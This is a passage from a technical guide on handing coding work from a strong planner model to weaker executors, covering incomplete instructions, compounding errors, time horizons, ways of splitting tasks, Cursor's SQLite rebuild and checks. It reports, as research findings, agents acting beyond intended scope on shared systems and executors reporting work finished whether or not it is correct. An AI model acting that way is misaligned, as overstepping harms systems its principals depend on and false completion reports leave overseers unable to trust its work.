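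When agents acted on an instruction that named the target exactly, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of runs. When they acted on the vaguest descriptions, which matched several objects, that share fell to 8.6 per cent, and they acted on a wrong object in 75.1 per cent. Agents still acted in about 60 per cent of runs with the vaguest descriptions, compared with 71 per cent when the target was clear. Instructions that were unclear about the action did less harm, because agents could often infer what to do if the target was unique.

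In Ji and colleagues' headline result, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which it did something, depending on the model and harness. As a share of all runs, the range was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

The agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread (64.0 per cent of runs) as when the effects were contained (65.5 per cent). They went beyond the intended scope most often on shared systems, in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2 per cent on infrastructure tasks. The job queue could have this problem if several queues take their retry limit from one configuration file. An executor told to raise "the limit" for emails could also raise it for payments. The planner should name the exact setting and the queues that must not change.

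### Do stronger models fill the gaps better?

The evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that stronger models handle incomplete instructions better. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Luna solved 83.8 and 82.5 per cent of tasks with complete instructions, and averaged 17.0 and 13.6 per cent over the six incomplete versions. Their scores with complete instructions were too close for the comparison to show much about the effect of capability. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro with both complete and incomplete instructions, but Pro ran out of time far more often under the five-minute limit.

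Pu and colleagues also compared two pairs of models from the same family, and in both pairs the stronger model lost more points. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 93 to 69 per cent and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash from 87 to 73. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that involve calling software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 100 to 47 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 87 to 39. All four models are far stronger than MiniCPM, so a very weak executor might still handle gaps much worse.

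When only the user knows a missing fact, moving the decision from the executor to the planner helps only if the planner notices that the fact is missing and gets it from the user. The planner has the advantage of reading the request before any code depends on a guess.

### Does asking a question help?

Giving the model someone to ask often helps. Pu and colleagues repeated their tests with a tool that let the model put questions to a simulated user, played by another model that had the missing information. On MCP-Atlas, the five models they tested gained between 21 and 32 points, but each still scored lower than it had with complete instructions.

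On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, only GPT-5.2 asked questions often, in 81 per cent of runs, and its score rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash asked in at most 12 per cent of runs, and their scores changed by +4, 0 and −1 points respectively. Asking probably helped GPT-5.2 less than its gain suggests. Without the tool for asking questions, it failed all 31 versions that Pu and colleagues had labelled as critical and solved all 69 others, so the labels were evidently based on its own runs. Some of those 31 failures were probably bad luck, and GPT-5.2 would have solved those versions in a fresh set of attempts without asking anything. Sonnet solved 45 per cent of the same versions without the tool.

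Whether a model asks seems to depend more on its family and harness than on its strength. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the software tasks, but it asked more often than Gemini 3 Pro on the office tasks. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 per cent of runs, while DeepSeek-V4 asked in under 2 per cent. The model they call Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10.5 per cent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, but they didn't test this.

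A prompt can also change how often a model asks questions. With the normal prompt, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 MCP-Atlas runs, and access to the user raised its partial-credit score by 23.3 points. When Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting to help and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions, and the gain was only slightly larger, at 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was busy, it asked 124 questions and the gain fell to 16.7 points. A brief that discourages questions can therefore do more harm than a few unnecessary questions would.

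Letting the executor ask questions helps least when the brief omits constraints. The agents in Huang and colleagues' experiment asked questions in about 32 per cent of runs with a missing goal, but in only 5 per cent of runs with missing constraints. To estimate the effect of answering, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same model's average under complete instructions. Success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent for missing constraints. This estimate assumes a perfect answer and ignores any violation before the question, so real gains would probably be smaller. A brief therefore has to state constraints outright, because the executor is unlikely to ask about them.

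## How does reliability fall as the number of steps grows?

Even a brief that settles every design decision can leave the executor a hundred steps to carry out. If each step has even a small chance of spoiling the result, a long task will usually fail. A simple formula shows how quickly these risks add up, though real agents depart from it in several ways.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an executor gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent of one another, and nobody repairs them. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and for *n* steps it is

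chance of success = pⁿ

An executor that is right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error in 37 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent per step, the figure is 90 per cent. Solving the formula for *n* gives the number of steps that the executor can complete with a required chance of success *s*:

n = ln s ÷ ln p

The chance of completing every step correctly falls to one half after about 69 steps if each step is 99 per cent reliable, and after about 693 if each is 99.9 per cent reliable. The table applies the formula to an executor and a planner with these two levels of reliability.

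| Steps | Executor, 99% per step (%) | Planner, 99.9% per step (%) | Capability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 90.4 | 99.0 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 90.5 | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1 | 36.8 | 36.8 |

The capability gap between the same two models therefore depends on the length of the task, and is small on a single step but large over a hundred. This is a reason to give the weaker model short tasks, where it does almost as well as the stronger one.

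The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to make the task fail, which is unrealistic for a coding agent. Working alone, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 58 per cent of Gu and Lin's DeepSWE tasks, in an average of 84 turns. The formula implies that it got 99.4 per cent of turns right. But many of those turns were searches, and recovering from a failed search usually takes only one more turn.

### Errors in carrying out a perfect plan

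*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested execution on its own by giving models the whole plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers told four Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion) to answer without reasoning first.

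All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. In both families, the larger models kept the total correct for more turns. By turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of having got every turn right. This corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn. At a constant 99 per cent, the chance would not have fallen below 50 per cent until turn 69.

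Some of this drop occurs because the total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup, while every later turn also requires an addition. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested the same sizes of Qwen3 on an easier task, keeping a written counter that goes up by one at each step. The models kept the counter correctly where they had failed to keep the running total, which Serval attributes to the lookup and two-digit addition that the total requires. The number of steps is therefore a poor predictor of reliability unless we also know roughly how hard each step is.

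Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varying the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers use the term *self-conditioning* for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in its context. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

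Self-conditioning can't explain why unbroken runs ended so early, because an unbroken run contains no mistakes that could make another more likely. It matters more in tasks that can continue after an error, as most software work can, because one repairable mistake may lead to others.

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Limiting the model to its most recent turns also helped, though this works unusually well for a running total because the model needs only the latest figure. Telling models to recheck their previous answers had mixed results because the checking filled the context and introduced new errors.

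The evidence that self-conditioning affects realistic agents is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it can't do the task.

The invented histories were not connected to any environment, but a coding agent's bad edit stays in the project after the harness removes it from the context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found, as its title indicates, that cleaning the history did harm when the error was still there. A harness that gives a struggling executor a fresh context should therefore also restore the files.

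### Time horizons and the constant failure rate

The length of a real task is easier to measure in human working time than in steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, which is how long skilled people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The 80 per cent horizon is the same measure for an 80 per cent chance. METR, the research organisation behind the work, estimates both by fitting a single curve to the model's results on tasks that take people from seconds to many hours.

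Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that the compounding formula roughly explains these results if steps are replaced by the minutes a human would need for the task. An agent would then have the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, and its 50 per cent horizon would be a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon would be 0.322 times the 50 per cent horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5). Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to this. Its 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15.

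Claude Opus 4.5's results did not fit a constant failure rate. On METR's original set of tasks, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A constant failure rate would put the 80 per cent horizon at about 93 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes according to METR (2026), but even 110 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of 35 minutes. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar mismatch, with horizons of about 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent, where a constant rate would predict almost four hours for the latter.

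These models therefore fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. For a task that takes a person ten hours, a constant failure rate gives Opus 4.5 a 24 per cent chance of success, while a METR-style curve through its two time horizons gives 39 per cent.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the idea that the failure rate is constant. Hamilton (2026) had fitted a *Weibull* curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall over time, to METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord notes that the fitted rate fell for every model, and concludes that an agent's risk of failure declines as it gets further into a task.

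### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The same curve can arise if the risk never changes within a task but some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 0.1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 2 per cent. An agent would succeed on 62 per cent of one-hour tasks and 49 per cent of two-hour tasks. If every task carried the same risk, 62 per cent success at one hour would imply only 38 per cent at two hours (0.62 squared). The agent in the example does better because its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy half.

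Tasks do differ in this way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the two explanations can't be distinguished from curves like Opus 4.5's, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If the risk is constant within each task, succeeding twice on a task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult task that is twice as long. If the risk falls during a task, succeeding twice should be as likely as succeeding once on an equally difficult task that is more than twice as long. Zhao found no model in METR's data whose results clearly showed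 a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the original release, the results suggested that the risk rises.

That second result is less certain. It disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, and it depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, such as long tasks having the same mix of difficulties as short ones. Zhao also notes that a rising risk could simply mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown an executor becoming more reliable as it works.

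The fitted curve may account for some of the mismatch. METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50 per cent horizon and lowers the 80 per cent one. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 80 per cent horizon was then close to a quarter of the 50 per cent one, not far from the third that a constant failure rate predicts.

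So the large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons doesn't mean METR observed reliable work up to 27 minutes and then a slow decline. But the model did fail on easy tasks, and those failures matter a great deal for delegation, where most tasks are short.

### Repair and early mistakes in software

Software tasks can be more reliable than the compounding formula predicts, because the executor can run the code and fix its mistakes. If one step in 100 goes wrong and no errors are repaired, the chance of completing 100 steps is 37 per cent. If tests lead the executor to repair nine out of ten of these errors without causing new ones, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use.

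An error can be repaired only if something reveals it. Suppose the executor in the job queue example decides early to keep the count of attempts in the worker's memory. Its tests pass because none of them restarts the queue. It then writes the code for dead workers and a page that displays the attempts, which both rely on the count in memory. Each of these steps is correct given the first decision. If someone notices the fault at step 60, much of the work has to be redone, although the formula would count only one error in 60 steps.

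Such decisions are hard to judge when they arise. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices between ways to continue a long task, and found that accuracy fell the later in the work the deciding evidence appeared. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest barely helped, changing GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy by −0.2 points and GPT-5.6-Luna's by +2.2. Leaving these decisions to a stronger planner may therefore help less than hoped, and it is worth testing an early choice, for instance by restarting the queue, before building on it.

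### How long a piece to delegate

The right length for a delegated piece of work depends on how often it has to succeed. The table shows, for several success rates, the longest task that a model with Opus 4.5's horizons would complete, measured in human working time. The first column of lengths assumes a constant failure rate, and the second uses a METR-style curve through both measured horizons.

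| Required success | Constant failure rate | METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 is far stronger than most executors in the experiments described so far, so a typical executor would need even shorter pieces of work. Under either assumption, a 50 per cent horizon is a very poor guide to what one can safely delegate. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent means cutting the work to about a seventh of its length under the more favourable assumption, and to about a fortieth under the other.

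The last row is too uncertain to use. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord points out that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, yet their 99 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 20.

A company that needs high reliability should therefore measure it on its own work instead of estimating it from a curve. Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence of 95 per cent reliability, since an executor that succeeds only 90 per cent of the time would have about a one in eight chance of doing the same. Ruling out a rate below 95 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level takes 59 successes in a row, on tasks typical of those the executor will receive.

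Splitting a long task into short pieces doesn't by itself make it more reliable, because every piece still has to succeed. For a five-piece task to succeed 80 per cent of the time, each piece must succeed about 96 per cent of the time. Whether splitting helps depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task, which is still unsettled. If the risk is constant, five short pieces together are exactly as likely to fail as one long task. If it rises, for example because the context fills up with mistakes, starting a fresh session for each piece should help.

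If Ord's revised view is right, however, each new session begins with the riskiest part of the work. On the METR-type curve, a model that completes a 27-minute task 80 per cent of the time would complete three separate nine-minute tasks without a failure only 69 per cent of the time. The more dependable benefit of short pieces is that someone can check each one before the next begins, so an error wastes minutes of work instead of the whole task.

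## How should a large task be split and handed over?

Pieces that each pass their own checks may still not work together. Whether they work together depends on where the planner divides the task, which pieces run at the same time, and what information each executor has about the others' work.

Suppose the company with the job queue also wants a page where staff can see and rerun the jobs that need review. The work is now large enough to divide.

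### Where to divide the work

A split *by interface* gives each executor a component and fixes the functions that connect the components. For example, one executor writes the retry rules and another writes the staff page, which calls `release_job(job_id)` to run a job again. The planner has to design that function in advance and assign it to one executor, or each may leave it to the other. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports a similar gap in an interpreter for the programming language Lua built by GPT-5.6-Sol. The main agent wrote the core and assigned nine standard libraries to subagents. The divided version failed 76 tests that a single agent's version passed. No agent had written the connection between the core and two of the libraries, which 69 of those tests needed.

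A split *by file* gives each executor a set of files that no one else may edit. This prevents merge conflicts, but the planner has to predict which files will change, and one rule can span several files. Suppose one executor edits the code that hands out jobs, another edits the code that handles failures, and both briefs ask for a limit of three attempts. If each executor adds a line that increments the attempt count, every failed run counts twice, and a job gets two attempts instead of three. Both changes can pass their own tests and merge without a conflict.

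In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) produced this kind of failure on purpose. A script changed a helper function in Django while GPT-5.5, which couldn't see the change, wrote code that called the function. Each change worked alone, but the combination failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the model received a short, accurate description of the other change, 89 of 108 runs avoided the failure. The researchers also had agents redo 417 pairs of related changes from Django's history, and only one of 834 runs failed this way. Developers had probably made those changes compatible during review, so nobody knows how common the problem is in ordinary parallel work.

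With a split *by acceptance case*, each executor makes one behaviour work, editing whatever files that requires. The planner has to write the cases first, but each executor can then run its case at the end of its piece. The drawback is that the pieces overlap. All four of the job queue's cases involve `fail_job`, so two executors working at once would edit the same lines. Executors therefore usually have to work one after another, and each has to rerun the earlier cases to check that it hasn't broken any.

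A task can be split *by phase* into investigation, editing and testing. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a five-stage workflow in which a main agent gives narrow tasks to fresh subagents and uses cheaper models for the mechanical ones. The planner has to specify what each executor hands over, because the next one starts without the previous one's context and won't know what the investigation missed.

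A planner can combine these methods. For the job queue, it could divide the work by acceptance case and then give each piece its own files:

| Piece | Files | What must work | When it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry rules | `migrations/`, `queue/claim.py`, `queue/failures.py` | Cases 1, 2 and 4 | Immediately |
| Dead workers | `queue/dead_workers.py` | Case 3 | After the retry rules |
| Staff page | `admin/`, `queue/release.py` | A job that needs review runs once more when staff release it | After the retry rules |

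The rule for jobs that are unsafe to repeat (case 4) belongs in the first piece. If it came in a later piece, the queue would retry card payments until an executor finished that piece.

### In sequence or in parallel?

The last column of the table is a simple *dependency graph*, which shows which pieces need the results of others. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, uses such graphs and distinguishes four arrangements: subtasks in parallel, subtasks in a chain, a mixture of the two, and a manager that assigns subtasks to workers. In the job queue, the dead-worker code and the staff page can proceed in parallel once the retry rules are finished.

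Working in sequence takes longer, but each executor sees the code its predecessor wrote, whereas executors working in parallel all start from the same old version. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compared ways to prevent conflicts in nine scripted scenarios. One scenario succeeded without coordination, four succeeded with a program that warned agents about conflicts, and all nine succeeded when a planner scheduled the work to avoid them. The warnings came too late when agents edited the same file at the same time. Because the scenarios were scripted, they test the scheduling but not how well a planner can predict which files each piece will need.

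A live shared workspace is also not enough by itself. *AgentRoom* (2026) found that uncoordinated agents in such a workspace shared files but not intentions, and did worse than a single agent.

The planner must also choose between handing out every piece at the start and planning in stages. If it hands out everything at once, it can't use what executors discover, and waiting for all of them can use up the time needed to combine their work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, it gave 22 commands to 20 subagents in one batch and waited for all of them. Only two had reported back when time ran out. Five others had written code, but the main agent never checked it or tested the combined program, which passed 92 of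 440 tests.

With *recursive* splitting, a planner divides the task into a few parts, and other planners divide those parts again until each piece is small enough for an executor. The planners can revise the remaining pieces as reports come in. This suits tasks that nobody could plan in detail at the start. But the expensive model stays involved throughout, and separate planners may make conflicting decisions.

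### A complete brief for one piece

This is a brief for the dead-worker piece, for an executor that knows nothing else about the task:

```
GOAL
When a worker dies, treat its job like any other failed job. The queue
currently hands the job out again, with no limit.

FILES
Edit: queue/dead_workers.py, tests/test_dead_workers.py
Read only: queue/claim.py, queue/failures.py
Another executor is working in admin/ and queue/release.py. Leave
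both alone.

DECISIONS ALREADY MADE
- A repeatable job runs at most three times in total.
- claim_job adds 1 to job.attempts when a worker takes the job. Do
  not change the count anywhere else.
- fail_job(job, error) decides whether a job runs again. Call it. Do
  not copy its rules.

LIMITS
- Do not change the database structure, any configuration file or the
  arguments of fail_job.
- Use only the test database. Never contact the payment service.

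ACCEPTANCE CASES
1. A repeatable job kills its worker every time. It runs three times,
   and its status is then "failed".
2. A repeatable job kills its first worker and then succeeds. It runs
   twice in total.
3. A job that is not repeatable kills its worker. It does not run
   again, and its status is "needs review".
4. All existing tests still pass.

STOP AND REPORT IF
- a case cannot pass unless you edit a read-only file;
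- you find code outside queue/release.py that also puts jobs back
  in the queue;
- a case contradicts another case or a decision above;
- the same test still fails after three different fixes.

FINAL REPORT (150 words at most)
Files changed, the command and result for each case, and any decision
you had to make yourself.
```

The file list and the decisions are meant to make the pieces fit together. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues likewise told the main agent to specify which files each subagent owned, which behaviours it had to match and how to verify them. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes a prompt telling the main agent to delegate self-contained subtasks in separate parts of the code and keep tightly coupled work for itself.

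The limits are explicit because the agents in Huang and colleagues' study rarely asked about limits that were missing. The stopping conditions cover mistakes in the split. If the planner overlooked another place that requeues jobs, or if `fail_job` itself has to change, the executor can't safely decide alone what to do, because other pieces depend on the same rules.

### Cursor's reconstruction of SQLite

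*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes a much larger test of recursive splitting at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's planner agents divide a goal into pieces and leave all the coding to worker agents, which do no planning. Lin suspects that this helps mainly because it keeps each agent's context small, rather than because many agents can work at once.

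The task was to rebuild SQLite, a database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of the program or internet access. Cursor graded the results on a suite of millions of database queries with known answers, and the agents did not know the suite existed. After four hours, the four configurations scored between 73 and 85 per cent, and all later reached 100 per cent. The costs come from Lin and a chart in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

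| Planner | Workers | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | 1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | 2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 10,565 |

Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own, for $5,153 and $20,057, but graded those runs only informally.

Workers cost $411 in the run with Opus and $9,373 in the run with GPT-5.5. The Decoder's figures suggest that token use contributed to this difference, though the article attributes it almost entirely to price. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times as many as the Opus run's 2.6 billion, at an average price per token only 1.4 times as high, so it cost 7.9 times as much overall. Price matters more for the workers alone, since the average for the Opus run includes its expensive planner. Still, much of the saving came from using fewer tokens, and token use could vary a lot from one run to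 the next. With Fable 5 as planner, planning cost slightly less than with Opus, but the same Composer workers used several times as many tokens.

The experiment also provides little evidence about weak executors, because the two models were almost equally capable on Cursor's own benchmark of coding tasks. Cursor lists Composer 2.5 at 63.2 per cent and Opus 4.8, at its two highest effort settings, at 62.1 and 63.8 per cent. Composer was just much cheaper, at 55 cents per task compared with $6 to $8 for Opus.

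### Coordination failures and Cursor's remedies

When Cursor ran an earlier version of its system on the same task, the agents often worked against each other. Sometimes two planners unknowingly built the same thing in different ways. With Grok 4.5, the earlier system divided its code into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, while the new system ended up with nine in total. Cursor now has planners make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and requires that each question be decided in only one branch of the work. Planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and a separate agent reconciles any that conflict. Code that relies on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to its document.

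Workers often edited the same files and handled the conflicts badly, either overwriting the other change or abandoning their own. Cursor now gives each conflict to a neutral agent that merges the changes. Many conflicts occurred in a few oversized files that each agent added a little to. One file in the earlier Grok run had 7,771 conflicts and edits from 1,173 agents. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks new changes to it while another agent splits it into smaller ones. The earlier run had more than 70,000 conflicts within two hours, while the new one had fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

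Agents could also be too reluctant to change shared code. Cursor therefore lets a worker make a small change outside its own area if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that depends on the old version then fails to compile, and the agent working on that code finds the comment and adapts. This works only if the compiler catches every affected place. It can do that for a renamed function, but not for a new rule about when to count an attempt. For the job queue, it is safer to send such changes back to the planner.

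Finally, Cursor had several reviewers check the work. They ran on different models, and some saw a worker's full transcript, some only its output and some only the code. No kind of reviewer caught every error, but different kinds tended to miss different ones. Lin suspects that the reviews contributed a lot to the quality of the result, and reports that they cost much less than the work they checked.

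Cursor made all these changes at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one helped. Together they seem to have made a large difference. With Fable 5 as planner, both versions of the system eventually passed the whole suite, but the earlier one needed 64,305 lines of code, while the new one needed 9,908.

The result warrants caution, partly because Cursor was testing its own product, and three of the four configurations used worker models that it describes as its own. It reports no repeated runs. It had also wanted to include GPT-5.6-Sol, but replaced it with GPT-5.5 after runs went out of control, so the perfect record leaves out a model that did badly. SQLite is also a favourable choice because its 835-page manual describes a finished design that is known to work, and most companies that want new software have nothing like that. Its source code is public, so the models may have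 learned parts of it in training. The test suite checks the answers to queries, not speed or whether data survives a crash.

### The opposite extreme: one step per piece

Cursor's planners stop dividing a piece of work when it is small enough for a worker. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

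The MAKER system used a separate call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini for every vote on a move. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because confused answers tended to have these faults. It collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. It completed the puzzle without an error.

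Voting can turn a fairly reliable model into an extremely reliable one. If each answer is right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), then the chance of choosing the right move is

chance per move = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

where *k* is the required lead. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per answer, a million moves without voting would almost certainly include an error. A required lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent.

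Voting is affordable only if the pieces are very small, because a vote for a longer piece counts only if every move in it is right. According to the researchers' formula, if a model gets 99 per cent of moves right and the whole puzzle must succeed 95 per cent of the time, splitting it into pieces of 100 moves costs about twice as much as splitting it into single moves, and pieces of 1,000 moves cost about 17,000 times as much.

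The method suits this puzzle unusually well. The prompt contains the strategy, and the model needs only the current position to apply it. Each step has one correct move, so a program can count votes by comparing text. Errors were also nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues tested the same 10,000 moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times.

Few steps in software meet these conditions. Adding the `attempts` column comes close. Two correct versions of the dead-worker code, however, could look quite different, so counting votes would require tests or another model to judge whether they are equivalent. Errors are also unlikely to be independent if the brief is unclear. If most executors take "a limit of three" to mean three retries, most will vote for the same wrong answer, and requiring a larger lead will make that answer more certain to win.

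Someone also has to work out the steps. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy because they wanted to test only execution, and they call generating strategies an important problem for future work. In preliminary experiments, they had agents vote on how to divide multiplications of large numbers, with promising results. Even if that succeeds, it may not carry over to software design, which usually lacks the single right answer that a multiplication has.

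### When is splitting worth the cost?

Lyu and colleagues compared a single GPT-5.6-Sol agent with a Sol agent that could delegate work to subagents. The subagents ran on either Sol or the weaker GPT-5.6-Luna. The comparison used 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In NL2Repo, the agent writes a complete Python library from a written description. In ProgramBench, it recreates an existing program, which it can run to compare results. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed and the average cost of a run.

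| Agents | NL2Repo (%) | Cost ($) | ProgramBench (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Sol agent | 67.7 | 3.02 | 76.2 | 5.69 |
| Sol with Sol subagents | 70.6 | 11.56 | 77.4 | 18.32 |
| Sol with Luna subagents | 65.3 | 5.12 | 74.0 | 6.08 |

Compared with a single agent, adding Sol subagents raised the score by one to three points but more than tripled the cost. Runs with Luna subagents scored lower than the single agent and still cost more, even though Luna costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol. This is presumably because Sol had to write briefs, read reports and combine the pieces. The differences in score could be chance, since two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average. In Gu and Lin's Delegent, the weaker models mostly searched and tested while the lead wrote the code, which left much less to combine.

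Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but a single agent could get much of the same benefit without splitting the work. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, Sol subagents raised the score by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. A short instruction telling a single agent to explore the original program thoroughly before writing any code raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by half. With the newer GPT-6.1-Sol, which checked its work for longer without being told to, subagents added only 2.8 points.

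Clearing an agent's context may help even when the task isn't split among several agents. On three hard tasks, with two generations of Sol, the researchers cleared a single agent's context every three hours and let it continue from its code. In all six comparisons, this agent made faster progress in the first hour than one that kept its context, but it finished clearly ahead in only one.

Splitting a small task can make an agent much less likely to solve it. Li and colleagues ran three coding agents with and without subagents on 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Codex solved 71 either way, but with subagents Claude Code fell from 83 to 59 and Kimi Code from 77 to 59. These fixes are often a few connected lines, which leaves little to divide. On 26 NL2Repo tasks, subagents raised Codex's score from 35 to 58 per cent and Claude Code's from 58 to 65, but lowered Kimi Code's from 58 to 46.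 With only 26 tasks, any of these three changes could be due to chance.

*When to Use Subagents* (2026) likewise concludes that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task have few connections, and that a single agent often does better when they have many. None of these experiments varied the size of the pieces while keeping everything else the same, so they don't establish a best size. They do suggest counting the decisions that two pieces would share. The staff page shares only a job status and one function with the rest of the queue, so it makes a sensible separate piece. The dead-worker code depends on the same count and rules as the retries, and its brief is many times longer than the one-line change it requires, so the planner should give that change to the executor that writes the retry rules.

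## How can the weaker model's work be checked?

An executor usually reports that its work is finished, whether or not the work is correct. If nobody notices a mistake, the next piece builds on it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured this effect with 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Ten models worked through the chains with a fresh session for each request, without being told whether earlier requests had succeeded. On average, they completed 51 per cent of the chains. A model's failure rate on requests was 9 to 19 percentage points higher when it built on an undetected mistake than when it started from the developers' own code.

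Checks range from running a compiler, which takes almost no time, to having an engineer spend an hour reviewing the work. A check's usefulness depends on how often it passes correct work and how often it passes incorrect work.

### How much does a check improve accepted work?

Suppose the executor is right with probability *s*, and a check passes right work with probability *a* and wrong work with probability *b*. Then

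chance that accepted work is right = sa ÷ (sa + (1 − s)b)

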